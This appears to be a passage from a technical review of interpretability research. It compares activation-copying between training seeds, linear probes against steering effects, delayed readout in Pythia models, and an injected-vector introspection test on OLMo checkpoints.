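They kept using this objective during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the same two models to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. The table gives accuracy on the mixed test.

| Treatment | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9% | 7% |
| Copy the teacher's outputs | 7% | 7% |
| Copy outputs, five times the weight | 11% | 10% |
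| Copy activations, then fine-tune normally | 13% | 10% |
| Copy activations, then limit drift from the model's own state | 16% | 17% |
| Copy activations before and during fine-tuning | 28% | 27% |

Copying the teacher's outputs raised how often the two models predicted the same most likely token as the teacher, from 81% to between 83% and 84%. But only copying the activations improved generalisation, so the activations must have carried something that the outputs on this text didn't. Most of the benefit disappeared when the team stopped the copying before fine-tuning, so a good map apparently has to survive fine-tuning.

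To examine this, the team fine-tuned all 278 models again with a penalty for changing their layer-five activations quickly. Accuracy within a group, which had been near its ceiling for most models, now ranged from 10% to 86% and better predicted accuracy on the mixed test. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning lets a model with a poor map fit the training examples by distorting the map. The penalty makes that harder, so a previously hidden difference in the maps shows up as a failure to learn.

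The team also used 274 different runs as teachers for the same poor model. Every teacher helped, and the gain correlated at 0.70 with the teacher's own score under the penalty. In a smaller experiment with 29 teachers, however, the gain didn't rise with the teacher's score after ordinary fine-tuning (r = −0.21). The activations therefore carry a real advantage, but not quite the same one that made some runs do better in the first comparison.

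### When the corpus keeps two groups apart

After varying only the seed, Yang and Park also changed the corpus by removing every statement that related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. The resulting models formed a separate internal map for each group of cities, because little in the remaining text determined where one map should lie relative to the other.

None of the 30 fine-tuning runs on these models scored above 20% on the mixed test. All of them fall below the team's 20.5% threshold for real generalisation, but the team chose that threshold partly because these models never exceeded 20%. Also, 25 of the 30 runs come from five pretrained models, each fine-tuned five times. On the ordinary corpus, 216 of 278 models failed to pass the threshold, so five picked at random from the 278 would all fail about 28% of the time. The accuracy scores are therefore modest evidence that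 the corpus made generalisation worse, and the separate maps are stronger evidence that it changed the models.

The team trained the models on the missing cross-group statements after pretraining, but this didn't close the gap. Accuracy on the mixed test never exceeded 19% in 25 runs. Copying activations from a teacher pretrained on the full corpus raised it from 8% to 32%. These networks could evidently learn a representation that holds both groups, but training on the missing statements after pretraining didn't produce one.

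### Could a probe have found the good runs?

A measurement taken before fine-tuning partly predicted which models would generalise. Yang and Park fitted a linear probe to each pretrained model's activations at the position where it would have to answer, using angle questions from within the groups. The 27 models with the highest probe scores, a tenth of the total, included seven of the 15 good runs, where random selection would give one or two. The other 20 models selected were disappointing, and eight good runs were missed.

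The probe's advantage over loss is also uncertain, because the confidence interval for the difference between seven good runs and two includes zero. Across all 278 models, the probe's correlation with accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning was 0.32, slightly weaker than the −0.41 for loss. The probe's correlation was 0.64 when the penalty kept the representation from changing quickly, probably because a measurement of the pretrained representation is less informative if fine-tuning then changes that representation substantially. The probe also requires questions from the future task, which a developer who has just finished pretraining may not have.

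### The same tests on Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment on the ten PolyPythias runs at each of two sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, cities and countries. The training text states which city each person lives in and which country each city is in. For 240 of the 400 people, it also includes a question about which country the person lives in, along with the answer. The test uses the same question for the other 160 people, so the model has to combine two facts to answer it. Random guessing would be correct 5% of the time.

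After ordinary fine-tuning, the seeds scored between 21% and 32% at the smaller model size and between 30% and 54% at the larger. The team then picked low-scoring seeds and pulled their activations towards either their own earlier activations or those of a high-scoring seed.

| Model and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Own activations as target | Strong seed's activations as target |
|---|---|---|---|
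| 160M, layer 10 of 12 | 22% | 26% | 40% |
| 410M, first model, layers 20 and 22 of 24 | 28% | 34–42% | 47–56% |
| 410M, second model, layers 20 and 22 of 24 | 37% | 31–37% | 48–55% |

Copying the strong seed's outputs left accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, as in the artificial world. The effect of copying layers depended on the settings. Copying early layers did not help, and in a first attempt at 410 million parameters, copying middle layers with a heavier penalty did no better than the control. The team then moved to deeper layers and lighter penalties.

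Some of the gain in Pythia might come from imitating any second model, since every teacher in the artificial world helped to some degree. Yang and Park selected the Pythia teachers by their scores with the drift penalty. One of the two 410-million-parameter teachers had scored only 30% after ordinary fine-tuning, among the lowest of the ten, but it still raised the first recipient to between 47% and 51%. Using a weak seed as the teacher would show how much of the gain such imitation explains.

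One of the 410-million-parameter recipients may also have been an outlier from the PolyPythias study. If so, the experiment partly repaired a failed run, which is less surprising than finding a hidden difference between two normal runs.

### A direction that a probe can read but steering can't use

Other results suggest that much of what probes detect has little effect on outputs. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) measured six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each, with one training run per size. It used four families of controlled questions, including some with distracting cues and some whose correct answer differs from what the model would usually predict.

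For each combination, Xun fitted a linear probe and calculated its AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUROC was at least 0.99 from step 1,000 onwards at every model size. The AUROC for the model's own answers improved much later. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.52 at step 1,000 to 0.91 at the end of training.

Xun then steered each model along its probe's direction and measured the average change e in the correct answer's lead over its closest competitor. Random directions of the same length gave a mean change μ and a standard deviation σ for comparison:

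z = (e − μ)/σ.

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, z lay between −2 and 2. Of the other five values, four were below −2 and occurred within the first 2,000 steps, and one was above 2. About two values would fall outside that range by chance, so five is weak evidence of any effect.

Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. There is good evidence that they become readable in these tasks, but no model showed a clear positive effect at its final checkpoint, so the study can't measure how long they take to become causal. Xun also preregistered two hypotheses about how the timing would change with model size and over training, but both tests were inconclusive. A replication on two OLMo-2 models found results in the same direction, but Xun rates it as weak.

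The steering may have been too weak to test whether the models use the information. The main edit had length 1 at every checkpoint. At the end of training, the largest model's activations typically had a component of 2.16 along the probe's direction, so the edit changed that component by less than half. Xun reports that the other preset strengths had no effect either. By contrast, Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled their persona vectors to the size of the activations, and even vectors from early in training could steer finished models.

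The probes could also have succeeded by picking up a surface cue in the question templates. Their near-perfect scores after 1,000 steps at every size are consistent with this, and Xun doesn't report how well they work on untrained networks. Steering along such a cue would be unlikely to change the answer.

Xun instead proposes that the models write more and more of the answer into the activations while the later computation uses it less. The evidence is that the component along the probe's direction grew up to 57-fold, while the effect of the edit stayed below about 0.11% of that component. But this ratio isn't a true percentage, because it divides a change in output scores by the size of an activation. It also shrinks as the component grows, even if each unit of the component keeps the same effect on the output.

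### Information that the output layer doesn't express

A model can also encode an answer before its output layer can express it. The final step in a language model is the readout, a matrix with one vector w for each token in the vocabulary. The token's score is h·w, where h is the last hidden state. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw.

The first term comes from the change in the hidden state, the second from the change in the readout, and the third from both changing together. A rise in accuracy could therefore mean that the model has learned something new, or that its readout has started to use information already in the hidden states.

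*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities in Pythia models. One task was to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". By step 512, or about 1 billion tokens, a probe on the last hidden state of the 6.9-billion-parameter model identified whether the subject was singular or plural with 93% accuracy, but the model chose the right verb 50% of the time, which is chance. By step 2,000 both scores were 100%.

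The readout developed slowly, but the hidden states also had to change before the model could answer. He et al. applied readouts from other intermediate checkpoints to the same step-512 hidden states, and the best scored only 49%. Those states encoded the subject's number, but along a direction that none of these readouts used to choose between the verbs.

On harder tasks the gap remained at the end of training.

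| Task (Pythia 6.9B) | Probe, untrained model | Probe, final model | Model's own choice, final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb after a short phrase | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Verb after a clause ("The author that admires the senators…") | 73% | 100% | 75% |
| Who receives a gift | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Which of two numbers is larger | 86% | 100% | 63% |

The last row is weak evidence of unused knowledge, because the probe already scores 86% on an untrained network. He et al. suggest that the probe learns a value for each number from the number's identity, without the model comparing the numbers. The second row is more convincing, especially for the one-billion-parameter model. There the probe's score rose from 56% to 100% by step 512, when the model chose the correct verb only 22% of the time, compared with 79% at the end of training. The 22% is far below chance, perhaps because the model matched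 the verb to the nearest noun. If so, it encoded the right subject but used another cue to choose the verb.

He and colleagues also tested whether it matters how fast the readout learns. They trained models with 31 million parameters on the same data from the same starting weights, changing only the readout's learning rate. At four times the normal rate, the loss after 0.27 billion tokens was 1.2 nats lower than in the ordinary run. At a quarter of the normal rate, the gap between probe and output closed at step 2,048, compared with step 1,024 in the other runs. Final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. Each setting had only one run, but the early differences are large.

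This matters for comparing corpora as well as for dating. If one corpus trains the readout faster, models trained on it could look more capable at an early checkpoint than models trained on another corpus, even though the hidden states of both contain the same information. Running a probe alongside the behavioural test would help researchers notice this.

### A signal that researchers planted themselves

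In most probing studies, nobody knows for certain what information the model has. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, avoided this problem by adding the information themselves. They gave checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B a list of nine sentences. While the model processed one sentence, they added a vector four times as long as a typical activation. They then asked the model which sentence had been altered.

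After 8.4 billion training tokens, a probe at layer 24 identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were correct 11.1% of the time, which is chance. In the released base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model's answers scored 89.6%. The gap again appears early and mostly closes with further training. But a model trained on so little text may not understand the question. The probe also learned the task from 288 labelled examples, whereas the model had none.

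The size of the gap also depends on the setting, which Rubin and colleagues chose after looking at a wider range. When they added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy was 37.7%, compared with 83.1% for the probe. In the main setting, the layer-24 probe already scored 37.2% before any training, so the architecture carries part of the signal by itself. Rubin and colleagues also point out that their comparison can't show whether the model's correct answers rely on the features the probe reads.

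### Which internal differences have consequences?

Yang and Park's models support two readings of this evidence. One is that internal measurements reveal differences that don't show up in loss or behaviour. In their models, copying activations improved what a model could learn, while copying outputs didn't. The sceptical reading is that researchers mostly measure differences that don't affect what a model does. The team summarised the geometry of each pretrained map in several standard ways, such as how many dimensions it occupies and how accurately a linear probe recovers the coordinates. None of these summaries had a correlation with later generalisation stronger than 0.16 in either direction. Yang and Park say they still don't know which property of the representation matters.

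The two readings are compatible because models can differ internally in ways that affect what they later learn, while the usual measurements miss those differences and pick up others. A gap in CKA or probe accuracy between models trained on two corpora is more like one of the failed summaries than a successful copying experiment, so it needs a separate test of whether it affects what the model does.

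The most direct way to test whether a model uses a direction for something it already does is to remove that direction. He and colleagues deleted eight directions from the hidden states of Pythia 1B at step 1,000, choosing those that contributed most to the correct verb's score. This removed at most 1% of each state's length, but accuracy on verb agreement fell from 78% to 50%, so the model clearly relied on those directions. The result doesn't conflict with Xun's, because the researchers didn't use a probe to choose the directions. But it suggests that a direction that separates two groups of texts well can be a poor choice for testing what the model uses.

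Removing an internal difference can't reveal an advantage that appears only after further training. Testing for such an advantage requires training one model to copy the activations of another, the teacher, with controls for the effects of the extra training, the penalty on drift and the teacher's outputs. This method could be applied to the models that Minder and colleagues pretrained with and without reflections on values, which scored almost the same before post-training and diverged afterwards. Researchers could train the model without reflections to copy the other model's activations on neutral text, then post-train it. They should repeat the experiment using a teacher that was also pretrained without reflections, but with a different seed. If only the teacher with reflections improved the scores after post-training, the reflections would have changed the representation in a way that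 affects the model's later behaviour.

It is uncertain how much of this variation between seeds carries over to large models. The Pythia results show that copying can work in models trained on ordinary text, but they cover only one artificial task and models of up to 410 million parameters. They also don't show that seeds with equal loss differ as widely as in the city world. Web text relates familiar things in many ways, so training on it may leave less to chance than training on a corpus of distances and angles. Large models seem most likely to show similar variation on rare subjects, which the text connects to little else.
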